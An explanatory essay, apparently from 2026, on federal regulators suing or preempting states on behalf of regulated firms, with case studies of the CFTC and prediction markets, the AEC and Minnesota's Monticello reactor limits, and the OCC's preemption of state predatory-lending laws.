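# Federal regulators that go to court against states on behalf of the firms they regulate, and what this predicts for AI

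## How a federal agency can stop a state from regulating a firm

On 2 April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives, sued Illinois, Connecticut and Arizona. The three states were enforcing their gambling laws against companies such as Kalshi and Crypto.com, which offer event contracts. These contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a game. According to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Sues States Over Prediction Markets in ‘Unprecedented’ Move* (2026), the agency sought injunctions against state officials, including the governors of Illinois and Connecticut, to protect its "exclusive jurisdiction".

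Whether federal law stops a state from regulating a firm depends on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or enters a field Congress has reserved. A statute can also give an agency exclusive jurisdiction, which makes it the only regulator of a stated activity. Before the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) claimed such jurisdiction, federal regulators of nuclear reactors, national banks and telephone networks made comparable claims and used them to keep states from applying their own laws to the firms those agencies regulated. Since December 2025 the federal government has also campaigned against state laws on artificial intelligence, although Congress has created no federal body with statutory power over AI developers.

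People have long argued about how much preemption is desirable. Supporters want firms with national markets to face one set of rules, written by an expert agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). Opponents want states to be able to try different policies, think citizens have more say over a state legislature than over Congress, and value state injury suits because they compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect.

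### The kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not an agency's wishes. In the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the contractor that employed the attacker. The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that such wartime claims interfere with federal interests. Six justices disagreed, because nobody could identify a constitutional provision or statute that barred the claim and because the military had never authorised the conduct at issue.

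Suppose Congress passes a statute on elevators. If it includes a sentence such as "no state may set its own standard for elevator cables", that is express preemption. If Congress instead creates federal licences, inspections and parts rules for every elevator in the country without mentioning the states, a court may infer that it left the states no room to regulate, which is field preemption. The Supreme Court has drawn that inference for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment, among other fields.

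Conflict preemption can apply even when federal law does not take over the whole field. It applies when a firm cannot obey both governments, for example if federal law requires elevator doors to open in a fire and state law requires them to stay shut. It also applies when a state gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do, for example by requiring one type of brake after Congress gave builders a choice of three so that buyers could compare them. Courts do not take "cannot obey both" literally. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has found compliance impossible even where the firm could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

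Preemption also varies in whether it lets states be stricter than the federal rule. Suppose the federal rule requires one elevator inspection a year. Floor preemption overrides a state rule that requires an inspection every two years, but not one that requires two inspections a year. Ceiling preemption overrides both. Nearly all disputes between agencies and states are about ceilings, or about whether Congress set one.

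Congress can also write a savings clause, which lists the state laws or powers that a statute leaves in force. A federal trucking statute bars state laws related to the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers but preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". In the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a man who lost a leg in a truck crash sued the broker that had hired the trucking company despite its poor federal safety rating. The broker, with partial support from the United States, warned that nothing would be left of the ban if the savings clause covered such suits. All nine justices let the suit proceed, reasoning that the statute would still bar the many state laws on prices and routes that have nothing to do with safety.

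Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. A clause that reads like a command to the states is valid only if courts can fairly read it as giving private parties a right or placing a restriction on them. The ban on state regulation of airline fares, for example, in effect gives airlines a federal right to set fares free of state control.

### The presumption against preemption

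Many federal statutes do not make clear whether they displace state law, so a court's starting assumption matters. Since a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court has often started with a presumption against preemption, which means that courts should not read a federal statute to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

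The justices apply the presumption against preemption unevenly. In 2000 they declined to use it for oil tankers because the federal government had a long history of regulating maritime commerce. In 2009 they used it for drug labels, even though federal officials had regulated those for over a century. In 2016 they suggested that it has no role where Congress wrote an express preemption clause. The Congressional Research Service found that by 2023 several federal appeals courts had stopped applying it to such clauses, while one still applied it in subjects the states have historically regulated.

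Two decisions from 2026 fit the downward trend. The Supreme Court decided the trucking case using the statutory text and dictionaries, and never mentioned the presumption even though the state-law claim won. Neither did the majority in the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and won more than $1 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. A federal statute bars state labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved the label without a cancer warning, so the Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. The same statute lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, so Missouri could ban Roundup even though it could not make Monsanto put a cancer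 warning on it.

Party labels are a poor guide to how these cases come out. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that *Hencely* had put Justices Thomas, Gorsuch and Barrett with the Court's three liberals, and doubted that Monsanto could get five votes. The difference was probably that Monsanto had an express preemption clause to rely on, while the contractor in *Hencely* had none. A state facing such a clause probably can't rely on the presumption against preemption.

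### What an agency can do, from a letter to a lawsuit

The mildest step is an interpretive letter, in which the agency tells a firm or a state how it interprets the statute it administers. The agency's head or general counsel can usually approve one without public notice and comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretations from that requirement. The letter does not bind courts, but a firm can cite it to a state regulator.

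An agency's next option is a friend-of-the-court brief in someone else's case. The Solicitor General, the Justice Department official who handles the government's Supreme Court work, decides whether the government files one in that court, and generally decides for the federal appeals courts too. Some agencies can file in the lower courts under their own names. Courts pay attention to these briefs but don't always follow them. The United States argued for preemption in all three of the 2026 Supreme Court cases above and won only *Monsanto*.

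A statement of interest serves a similar purpose, usually in a trial court. The Justice Department uses it to give the federal government's view in a case to which the department is not a party. A federal statute lets the Attorney General send a department lawyer to look after federal interests in any pending suit, in state or federal court. The agency can ask for a statement, but the department decides whether to file one.

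A preemptive rule or order is a much bigger undertaking, since it can displace state law across the whole country. For a rule, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer the important ones. The head of the agency then signs the rule, or a majority of the commissioners votes for it, and the White House reviews significant rules. An order settles a particular matter and may involve less public process. *Monsanto* rested partly on such decisions, the EPA's approvals of a single product's label. Either way, the agency needs authority from Congress. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that without it an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone preempt". A president cannot simply supply that authority by executive order, because the order also needs a basis in a statute or in the president's own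 constitutional powers.

Intervention means joining an existing lawsuit as a party. The government can then offer evidence, ask for an injunction and appeal, none of which a friend of the court can do. An agency normally needs the Justice Department's approval to intervene, and the Solicitor General makes that decision in the appeals courts. A judge must also allow it unless a statute gives the government a right to join.

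The strongest step an agency can take is to sue the state itself. Under federal law, only the Justice Department can litigate for the United States and its agencies unless another statute provides otherwise. Such statutes let the CFTC and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, send their own lawyers to the lower courts. They still need the department to sue in the name of the United States, and the CFTC and the department brought the April 2026 cases together.

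To sue a state, the United States must show an injury of its own, and interference with a federal programme usually counts. It must also identify a federal law that displaces the state's. The Supremacy Clause does not itself create a right to sue, so where no statute authorises the case, the government relies on the courts' traditional power to issue injunctions. To get an injunction before trial, it must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an order. In its complaint filed in federal court in Wisconsin on 28 April, the CFTC (2026) described that harm as disruption of the markets it regulates and damage to its ability to apply its own rules.

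The United States can also overcome legal obstacles that stop a firm. States are immune from most private suits, which is why firms sue state officials instead, but they are not immune from suits by the United States. The Anti-Injunction Act also limits federal courts' power to halt proceedings in state courts. Arizona had filed twenty criminal counts against Kalshi, and Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Loses Bid to Halt Arizona Criminal Suit As CFTC Acts* (2026) reported a federal judge's ruling that the Act barred Kalshi's request to halt the prosecution. The trade publication InGame noted that, under appeals court precedent, the Act probably does not bind the federal government. The US District Court for the District of Arizona (2026) had joined the government's suit to Kalshi's, and on 5 May, according to the law firm Katten, it gave the government the kind of protection it had refused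 the company.

An early injunction does not settle what the statute means. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona and Nevada, ruled largely against Kalshi in its separate dispute with Nevada, *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*.

### How much weight an agency's own view carries

Whichever step it takes, the agency tells a court that the statute it administers bars the state from regulating the firm. The weight the court gives to that reading is called deference, and the rules on deference have changed considerably.

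Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a judge gives an agency's interpretation as much weight as its persuasiveness warrants. The judge considers how thorough and well reasoned it is, and whether the agency has held it consistently. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

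Chevron never clearly covered preemption itself. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), the Supreme Court deferred to the Comptroller on the meaning of "interest" in the national banking statute, but it assumed, without deciding, that judges should decide for themselves whether a statute preempts state law. In practice, if everyone agrees that a statute displaces state limits on "interest", an agency that defines the word can largely decide which state laws survive.

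In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a statement by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its approval of a drug label overrides state claims over that label. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and won a Vermont verdict over its label. The FDA's statement appeared in the introduction to a 2006 rule, but Congress had not authorised the agency to preempt state law directly. The FDA had also said in its original proposal that the rule would not preempt state law, so the public had no fair chance to object, and it had dropped without a proper explanation its long-held view that state suits were useful. The Court did accept that an agency may know better than judges how a state rule affects a federal programme, so courts can give Skidmore weight to its explanation of that effect, but not to a bare conclusion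 that state law must yield.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled Chevron. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's reasoning. Earlier decisions that relied on Chevron remain precedents. The change seems to help states, because an agency that stretches a vague statute to cover a new industry can no longer win just by showing that its reading is reasonable.

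*Monsanto* shows the limits of *Loper Bright*. Durnell cited *Loper Bright* to argue that the EPA's labelling procedures went beyond its statute. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had told the EPA to write regulations and determine whether each label complies, and had given preemptive force to requirements imposed "under" the statute. The EPA did not need deference because Congress had given it the decision. *Loper Bright* therefore weakens an agency far more when it is only interpreting a statute than when it is exercising a power Congress plainly gave it. Justice Thomas, writing alone, questioned whether agency action can count as supreme "Law", but he joined the majority opinion in full.

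### Four questions for each episode

The later disputes involve very different industries and statutes, and four questions make it possible to compare them.

- Who asked for the action? The request may have come from the firms, from the White House or from inside the agency.
- What did Congress write? An express clause, a grant of exclusive jurisdiction and a savings clause lead to different results, and sometimes a statute contains all of them.
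- Did the agency put a rule of its own in place of the state's? If it did not, the firm may end up with no rule on the subject at all.
- What did the courts decide? An early injunction, a final judgment and a case that the parties dropped are worth very different amounts as evidence.

An agency can enforce Congress's choice and help a firm in the same act, so a firm's request for help does not show that the agency was wrong to give it. If Congress wanted one national label for each pesticide, the government's support for Monsanto defended that choice and also spared the company a jury verdict. Justice Thomas agreed that the statute barred Durnell's claim, but he complained in a footnote that broad grants of power to agencies often benefit large established companies and harm smaller competitors and consumers.

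## The Atomic Energy Commission and Minnesota's stricter reactor limits, 1967 to 1984

In June 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed the country's nuclear reactors, allowed the utility Northern States Power to start building one at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi about thirty-five miles from Minneapolis. Soon afterwards the company asked Minnesota's new Pollution Control Agency for a permit to discharge radioactive waste into the river. The agency eventually set limits far below the federal ones. These limits were an early example of a state safety experiment, a state rule that tests a safety requirement federal law has not yet imposed.

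Congress had given the AEC two conflicting duties, to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC also ran the reactors that made plutonium for American weapons, so a tighter radiation standard could cost the agency itself money.

### What Minnesota required

Two University of Minnesota scientists and the mayor of Minneapolis objected to the discharge. The state agency had nobody who could judge the risk, so after a long search it hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a professor of sanitary engineering. He had already challenged the AEC over radioactivity in the Columbia River while working for the US Public Health Service. The historian J. Samuel Walker tells the story in *Radiation Standards*, a chapter of his history of nuclear regulation for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in the 1970s.

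AEC rules capped the dose to any member of the public outside a plant at 500 millirem a year. Natural sources then gave people somewhat more than 100. The Atomic Energy Commission (1970) told Representative Joseph Karth that the company had calculated it could release 0.48 curie of radioactive gas per second from Monticello's stack and stay under that cap, and had proposed that figure as its limit. The draft permit that Minnesota sent to the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) allowed 0.01 curie per second, averaged over a year, or about 2 per cent as much. For water in the plant's discharge canal, it allowed 100 picocuries per litre above the natural background. Tsivoglou estimated that, overall, the permit allowed no more than two or three per cent of the releases the AEC would accept.

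The permit also specified how the company had to meet the limits. It had to filter radioactive iodine out of the stack gas with charcoal or an equally effective method, treat even the water from floor drains, and develop a way to find leaking fuel rods among the 23,716 in the reactor. If stack releases rose above 0.30 curie per second and the operators couldn't bring them down within fifteen minutes, a valve would close and shut down the reactor. These terms covered only the first year of operation, and the state agency planned to write new ones using that year's measurements.

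Tsivoglou argued that a plant should release as little as it reasonably could, even when a larger release would probably do no harm. He did not oppose nuclear power. He thought the international limits behind the AEC's rules were already cautious, and he rejected demands for zero releases as impractical and unnecessary.

Northern States called the limits "unnecessarily strict". It expected its releases to stay at or below 1 per cent of the AEC's limits most of the time, but it feared that low river flow would raise concentrations in the water and force the plant to close. Minnesota's stack limit was also tight, because the company expected typical releases of about 0.01 curie per second, exactly the annual average the state would allow.

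### The AEC wanted the lawsuit more than the company did

On 3 May 1969 the AEC published an opinion by its general counsel that states had no power to regulate reactors or their discharges for radiation safety. Five days later it sent the state agency a letter summarising the opinion. John Badalich (1969), the agency's director, thanked the AEC for its legal advice and replied that the agency had approved the permit on 12 May.

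The AEC then looked for a way into court. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, that states should be free to impose stricter rules. One of DuBridge's staff thought the AEC might be right on the law but was picking a fight that "in the end they cannot win and perhaps should not". The AEC answered that other states would copy Minnesota and that the nuclear power programme would stop or shrink sharply.

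Northern States sued Minnesota in August 1969, and the AEC asked the Justice Department to intervene on the company's side. Although a senior Justice Department official put the company's chance of winning at about 80 per cent, according to the NRC history, the department declined, mainly because the White House did not want the federal government to challenge in court a state's right to set its own standards.

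The company mainly wanted to open its plant, so that autumn it tried to settle. The AEC objected. Commissioner James Ramey wrote, with the whole commission's approval, that a compromise would leave the legal question open and weaken the AEC's position against other states. The talks failed anyway. In February 1970 the company agreed to obey Minnesota's limits while continuing to argue in court that the state had no right to set them. The AEC needed the company's lawsuit because it could not bring its own, which makes it hard to see this as an industry using its regulator to escape a state rule.

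### How two judges found that Congress had reserved the field

The Atomic Energy Act never expressly gave the AEC sole control over reactor discharges, and both sides agreed that the company could obey both governments. The case therefore depended on field preemption, and mostly on a section Congress added to the Act in 1959.

Under that section, a state governor can sign an agreement with the AEC for the state to take over protecting the public from radiation from certain radioactive materials, in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The AEC cannot hand over regulation of the construction and operation of reactors. A savings clause leaves states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Minnesota, which had signed no agreement, read the section as stopping the AEC from giving up its power over reactors, but not stopping a state from adding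 to the federal rules.

The trial judge ruled for the company in December 1970, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, affirmed by two votes to one. In *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Matthes (1971) inferred from the text of the 1959 amendment that states did not already have power over radiation. If they had, Congress would not have needed to recognise that power in states that signed agreements, or to confine the savings clause to other purposes. The congressional committee behind the amendment had been more direct, writing in its report that reactors would remain the AEC's "exclusive responsibility". Matthes also relied on the detail of federal licensing and the need for uniform rules.

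He also gave "respectful consideration" to the AEC's own reading of the statute. The AEC had published that reading only nine days before Minnesota approved the permit, but it had not invented the position for this dispute. Its lawyers had told Congress much the same in 1959.

Judge Van Oosterhout dissented, in effect applying the presumption against preemption because Minnesota's limits protected public health. He drew support from the 1959 hearings, where the committee's lawyer asked whether the bill should state outright that reactors were a federal responsibility, and gave Minnesota's early reactor regulations as an example of the uncertainty. The AEC's lawyer preferred to leave the details to the courts. Van Oosterhout took this to mean that Congress had seen the problem and left it unsolved. He also pointed out that the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Minnesota's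 limits were reasonable or would hold back nuclear power.

The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without writing an opinion. The AEC had already given Monticello its operating licence in January 1971, a month after the trial judge ruled against the state. Minnesota's permit had provided for a year of operation under binding state limits, which never took place.

### The case for a single regulator

The AEC had good reasons for wanting to be the only regulator. In 1969 it paid for about 90 per cent of the country's research into the health and environmental hazards of radiation, while Minnesota relied on one consultant. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that waste limits affect a reactor's design and cost, so different limits in different states could have forced manufacturers to redesign each plant. Monticello's owner also sold electricity in several states through a shared grid, so people outside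 Minnesota would bear some of the cost if the plant shut down.

The AEC's greatest fear was that states would use safety rules to keep reactors out altogether. Matthes also wrote that states might be so "overprotective" that they would needlessly hold back the industry. The risk was real, but Minnesota's permit is poor evidence for it. The state let the plant open, consulted an expert who wanted it to succeed, and asked for equipment that existed or that the company could plausibly develop. The courts decided the case without determining whether the limits would have been expensive in practice, so that remains unknown.

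### Did Minnesota move the federal limits?

After winning in court, the AEC adopted numbers close to the Minnesota limits it had fought. The order of events only partly supports the conclusion that Minnesota changed federal policy despite losing the case.

AEC staff had started work on tighter rules before Minnesota acted. In July 1968 Forrest Western, who ran the AEC's radiation standards division, proposed that plants keep releases "as low as practicable", but his draft contained no sharp numerical cuts. In March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou's report reached the state agency, Western and his deputy proposed cutting permitted radioactivity in reactor water to 1 per cent of the existing level. They gave the same reasons as in 1968 and did not mention Minnesota. Walker, in the NRC history, thought the proposal's timing and content suggested that the dispute was also a motive.

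Some of the strongest resistance to tighter limits came from inside the AEC. The division that made plutonium complained that critics would demand the same limits at its own reactors, at major expense and with no gain in safety. Another division feared the limits would threaten its plan to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Commissioner Theos Thompson shared these worries but admitted that other states would probably follow Minnesota if the AEC did nothing. The commissioners rejected the numerical cuts in October 1969, then accepted a softer version in February 1970. Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, then threatened to withdraw his support, and they took the numbers out. In the rule they published for comment that March, they asked only for releases "as low as practicable".

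The AEC then came under pressure from several sides to set numerical limits. Nineteen nuclear utilities and suppliers asked for them because nobody could design a plant to meet a phrase as vague as "as low as practicable." John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, were telling the public that radiation at the existing limits would cause many cancers. President Nixon created the EPA in 1970, and the AEC worried that the new agency would announce stricter limits first. In June 1971 the AEC overrode Holifield and proposed numerical guides, known as Appendix I, for the most common type of reactor. Operating reactors generally met the proposed levels already. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1971) presented the guides as a way to help companies meet the "as low as practicable" rule.

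Minnesota probably pushed AEC staff to move from a general principle to specific numbers, and it made the old limits much harder to defend in public. But it was not the only cause of the result, since the AEC dropped the numbers in 1970, at the height of the Minnesota dispute, and restored them only after others had started asking for them.

Minnesota also kept arguing after it lost, and was one of the main participants when hearings on Appendix I opened in January 1972, alongside the utilities, General Electric and a coalition of citizens' groups. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate the industry. Its research and development work went to a new energy agency, and its licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC adopted the final Appendix I guides in 1975, in its *Numerical Guides for Design Objectives and Limiting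 Conditions for Operation*.

| | Releases to air | Releases to water | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC limits, 1969 | 500 millirem a year; 0.48 curie per second proposed for Monticello | Safe to drink for a lifetime under the 500-millirem cap | Binding |
| Minnesota permit, 1969 | 0.01 curie per second | 100 picocuries per litre above background | Binding until the court ruling |
| AEC proposal, 1971 | 5 millirem a year per site | 5 millirem a year per site, and 5 curies a year per reactor, excluding tritium | Design target |
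| NRC guides, 1975 | 5 millirem a year to the whole body per reactor, 15 to the skin | 3 millirem a year to the whole body per reactor, 10 to any organ | Design target |

Minnesota limited the radioactivity a plant released, while the later federal guides mostly limited the dose people received, so the two can only be compared roughly. If releasing 0.48 curie per second from the stack corresponded to a dose of 500 millirem a year, Minnesota's limit of 0.01 curie per second corresponded to about 10 millirem. On that estimate, the 1975 federal guide for air was about twice as strict as Minnesota's limit when applied to a single reactor, though a site with several reactors could release more.

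The federal numbers were less binding. They were design targets, and the 500-millirem cap remained in effect. A company had to take corrective action only when its releases over three months ran at about twice the target rate. The NRC also required extra equipment whenever it cost less than $1,000 for each man-rem it prevented (one man-rem is equivalent to one millirem to each of a thousand people). Earlier publications had valued preventing a man-rem at about $10 to $980.

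A federal standard can also become weaker again. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed revising its radiation rules after reconsidering the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable and the assumption behind it, that even a small dose carries some risk. If the NRC relaxes its limits on reactor discharges, *Northern States* will still prevent Minnesota from restoring the stricter limits it once set.

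### Where the Supreme Court left room for states

In 1976 California stopped licensing new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities challenged the moratorium, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) all nine Supreme Court justices let it stand. California argued that its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to send spent fuel might fill their storage pools and have to shut, leaving customers to pay.

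Justice White agreed with the Eighth Circuit that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and wrote that a moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the price. He accepted California's economic explanation and declined to look for another motive, partly because a state could block reactors anyway by finding them uneconomic. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have let a state ban new reactors even for safety reasons.

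The result is a little perverse. Preemption blocked Minnesota's tighter limits on a reactor it had allowed, but let California refuse new reactors entirely, which was the kind of state rule the AEC most feared.

*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) also allowed injury suits under state law. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was found to be contaminated with plutonium in November 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punishing it for unsafe conduct amounted to regulating nuclear safety. The United States also opposed the punitive award, arguing that it interfered with federal penalties.

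Five justices disagreed because Congress had assumed, when it limited the industry's liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, that injured people could sue under state law. White, writing again for the majority, admitted that such suits were in tension with exclusive federal control of safety, but concluded that Congress had accepted that tension. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the decision let untrained juries in every state judge whether a federally licensed plant was operating safely.

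## The Comptroller of the Currency against state lending laws, 1999 to 2009

American banks, unlike the owners of nuclear reactors, can choose whether their main regulator is a state or the federal government. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department that dates from the Civil War. A bank can switch between the two charters, and it then pays its supervision fees to the new regulator instead of the old one.

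In 2003 the OCC exempted national banks from a Georgia law against abusive mortgages. In 2004 it extended the exemption to similar laws in every state, and in 2005 it sued New York's attorney general to stop him from investigating national banks.

### What Congress had written

The National Bank Act of 1864 lets national banks carry on "the business of banking". A separate section lets them make mortgage loans, subject to "restrictions and requirements" that the Comptroller sets. Neither provision sets a general rule for which state laws apply to national banks, so for more than a century courts decided the question one state law at a time.

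The leading case is *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). Florida barred most banks from selling insurance, although a federal statute let national banks sell it from small towns. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the bank. It reasoned that Congress would not normally want a state to forbid or significantly impair a power that Congress had explicitly granted. But states could still regulate national banks if the regulation did not "prevent or significantly interfere with" the bank's use of its powers. Earlier, the Court had let Kentucky collect abandoned deposits from national banks (1944) but struck down a New York law that stopped them from advertising for savings deposits (1954).

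Another clause, 12 U.S.C. 484, protects national banks from "any visitorial powers", meaning powers to inspect and supervise them, except those that federal law authorises or that are "vested in the courts of justice". It does not define visitorial powers, so lawyers could argue about whether a state was using them when it sued a bank for breaking a valid state law.

### One loan under Georgia's law

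In 1999 North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory mortgage lending, which usually means loans that drain a homeowner's equity or that the borrower has little chance of repaying. The law restricted loans with very high fees or interest, required counselling for their borrowers, and banned refinancing that brought the borrower no real benefit. Georgia followed with its Fair Lending Act, which took effect on 1 October 2002. People considered it the toughest such law in the country, according to CU Times' *OCC Preempts Georgia Predatory Lending Law, Proposes Preemption Clarifying Rule* (2003).

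Suppose a Georgia homeowner owed $92,000 on a two-year-old mortgage, and a lender offered to replace it with a $100,000 loan. Her monthly payments would fall slightly, but the remaining balance would come due after five years. The extra $8,000 would all go to the lender's points and fees, so she would receive no cash. Fees that large would make this a "high-cost home loan", the most tightly regulated of the Act's three categories.

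The lender would have to tell her that the loan was high-cost, and she would have to receive counselling before it could lend. The Act banned the large final payment. Because her existing mortgage was less than five years old, the lender could not refinance it unless the new loan gave her a reasonable "tangible net benefit". The slightly lower payments might count as one, but the lender could not be sure until a court had looked at all the circumstances. If the lender broke these rules, she could sue for her losses, statutory and punitive damages, and her lawyer's fees.

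The greatest difficulty arose when lenders sold their loans, commonly into large pools of mortgages that backed securities for investors. Georgia made anyone who bought a high-cost loan liable for every claim the borrower had against the original lender. A pool that had paid $100,000 for this loan could therefore owe punitive damages for the original lender's conduct, and nobody could calculate the maximum. The credit rating agency Moody's concluded that loans covered by the Act were too risky to include in such pools. Its competitor Standard & Poor's announced that it would stop rating securities that contained Georgia mortgages, and lenders cut back in the state.

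Georgia's legislature responded on 7 March 2003 by capping what buyers of loans could owe, giving a defence to buyers who had checked the loans carefully, and abolishing the middle category of loans. It kept the restrictions on high-cost loans, and the rating agencies still placed limits on rating securities that contained them. But Georgia had repaired much of the damage nearly five months before the OCC acted.

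### From one bank's request to a rule for every state

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the OCC's counterpart for federal savings associations, or thrifts, which specialise in home loans, acted before the OCC did. It already claimed that its rules occupied the whole field of thrift lending, and on 21 January 2003 it concluded that most of the Georgia law did not apply to federal thrifts.

Eight days later National City, a banking group that owned the subprime lender First Franklin, also asked the OCC for an exemption. The OCC received 76 comments on the request. Banks and their trade associations supported it, while Georgia's governor, the national association of state attorneys general, consumer groups and several members of Congress opposed it. Some opponents argued that Georgia's amendments had made the request pointless, but National City confirmed that it still wanted an answer.

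Comptroller John Hawke granted the request on 30 July 2003 and at the same time exempted every other national bank that made mortgages in Georgia. In the order, printed in the Federal Register (2003), he reasoned that Congress had let national banks make mortgages subject only to federal conditions, so a state could not add its own.

The order also relied indirectly on the OTS's decision. A national bank may charge as much interest as the most favoured lender in its home state. Under Georgia's amended Act, whenever federal law exempted a type of federally chartered lender, state-chartered lenders of the same type became exempt too. The OTS had exempted federal thrifts, so Georgia's state-chartered thrifts were also exempt. The OCC concluded that national banks in Georgia could charge as much interest as those thrifts could.

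After the OCC's order, the same clause covered Georgia's state-chartered banks. Six days after the order, David Sorrell, the state's banking commissioner, wrote to all of them about its effect in a *Declaratory Ruling* (2003). The Act now applied mainly to independent brokers and to mortgage companies that were not bank subsidiaries.

National City had also asked the OCC to declare that federal law occupied the field of mortgage lending. Hawke thought this question was too large for an order about one state, so he opened a national rulemaking alongside the order. The OCC received about 2,600 comments, which it described in *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004). About 85 per cent of the opposing comments came from the real estate industry, whose members feared that banks would start selling houses without state licences.

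On 7 January 2004 the OCC issued two rules. The first let a national bank disregard any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" the full use of its federal powers, unless another federal law made that state law binding. This wording covers more state laws than Barnett's "prevent or significantly interfere". Georgia's counselling requirement delayed a loan and added a small cost, but a bank could still make the loan, so a court might well have found no significant interference. But the requirement was a condition on lending, so the OCC's rule let national banks ignore it.

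The OCC (2004) denied that it had changed the test. It pointed out that *Barnett* quoted older decisions that used words such as "hamper" and "impair", and argued that the Supreme Court had never treated one phrase as the only standard. The OCC took the word "condition" partly from *Barnett*.

Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, became the rules' best-known critic. In his *Testimony of Arthur E. Wilmarth, Jr* (2004) to the Senate banking committee, he argued that *Barnett* used "condition" in a much narrower sense. Florida had claimed that national banks needed the state's permission to use a power Congress had given them, and the Court had refused to read that condition into the statute. It had not ruled out ordinary requirements that a state places on every lender. Congress had also used the words "prevent or significantly interfere" when it wrote the *Barnett*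 test into a 1999 statute on insurance sales. Wilmarth seems to have been right about the meaning of *Barnett*.

The OCC had a stronger argument for mortgages, because Congress had expressly told the Comptroller to set restrictions on them. For credit cards and deposits, the OCC had only its general powers. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld an earlier OCC rule that overrode state limits on adjustable-rate mortgages. Wilmarth replied that the mortgage statute also bound the Comptroller to standards shared by all the federal banking agencies, and that those standards required banks to obey "all real estate related laws", which would include state ones.

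The OCC left in place state laws on matters such as contracts, injuries, crime, zoning and debt collection, which it called the "legal infrastructure" of banking. It did not claim to occupy the whole field, as the OTS did, but it described its list of displaced mortgage laws as "substantially identical" to the OTS's.

The second rule, on visitorial powers, barred states from "prosecuting enforcement actions" against national banks, even under state laws that still applied to them. According to Wilmarth, a state could ask a court to declare that its law covered a bank, but the OCC would decide whether to enforce it. Both rules also covered operating subsidiaries, which are companies, usually chartered by a state, that a national bank controls and uses for business it could legally do itself.

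### The value of a national charter

Congress gives the OCC no money. Fees from national banks paid for an average of 96 per cent of its budget between 1999 and 2004, according to *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In December 2004 the twenty largest banks contributed about 57 per cent of those fees. Bank of America alone paid $40 million in 2002, roughly a tenth of the OCC's budget.

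Hawke openly used preemption to attract banks. In a February 2002 speech, he called operating under one set of federal laws, free of state supervisors, "a major advantage of the national charter". A few weeks earlier, he had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "not the least bit ashamed to promote it".

JPMorgan Chase and HSBC then moved from state to national charters in 2004, and Harris, the Chicago bank owned by the Bank of Montreal, followed in 2005. National banks' share of all bank assets rose to 67 per cent in 2004, from an average of about 56 per cent between 1992 and 2003. Conversions raised the OCC's fee income by about 8 per cent, or $23 million, almost all of it from one bank. One state regulator lost about 30 per cent of its revenue when two of its largest banks left.

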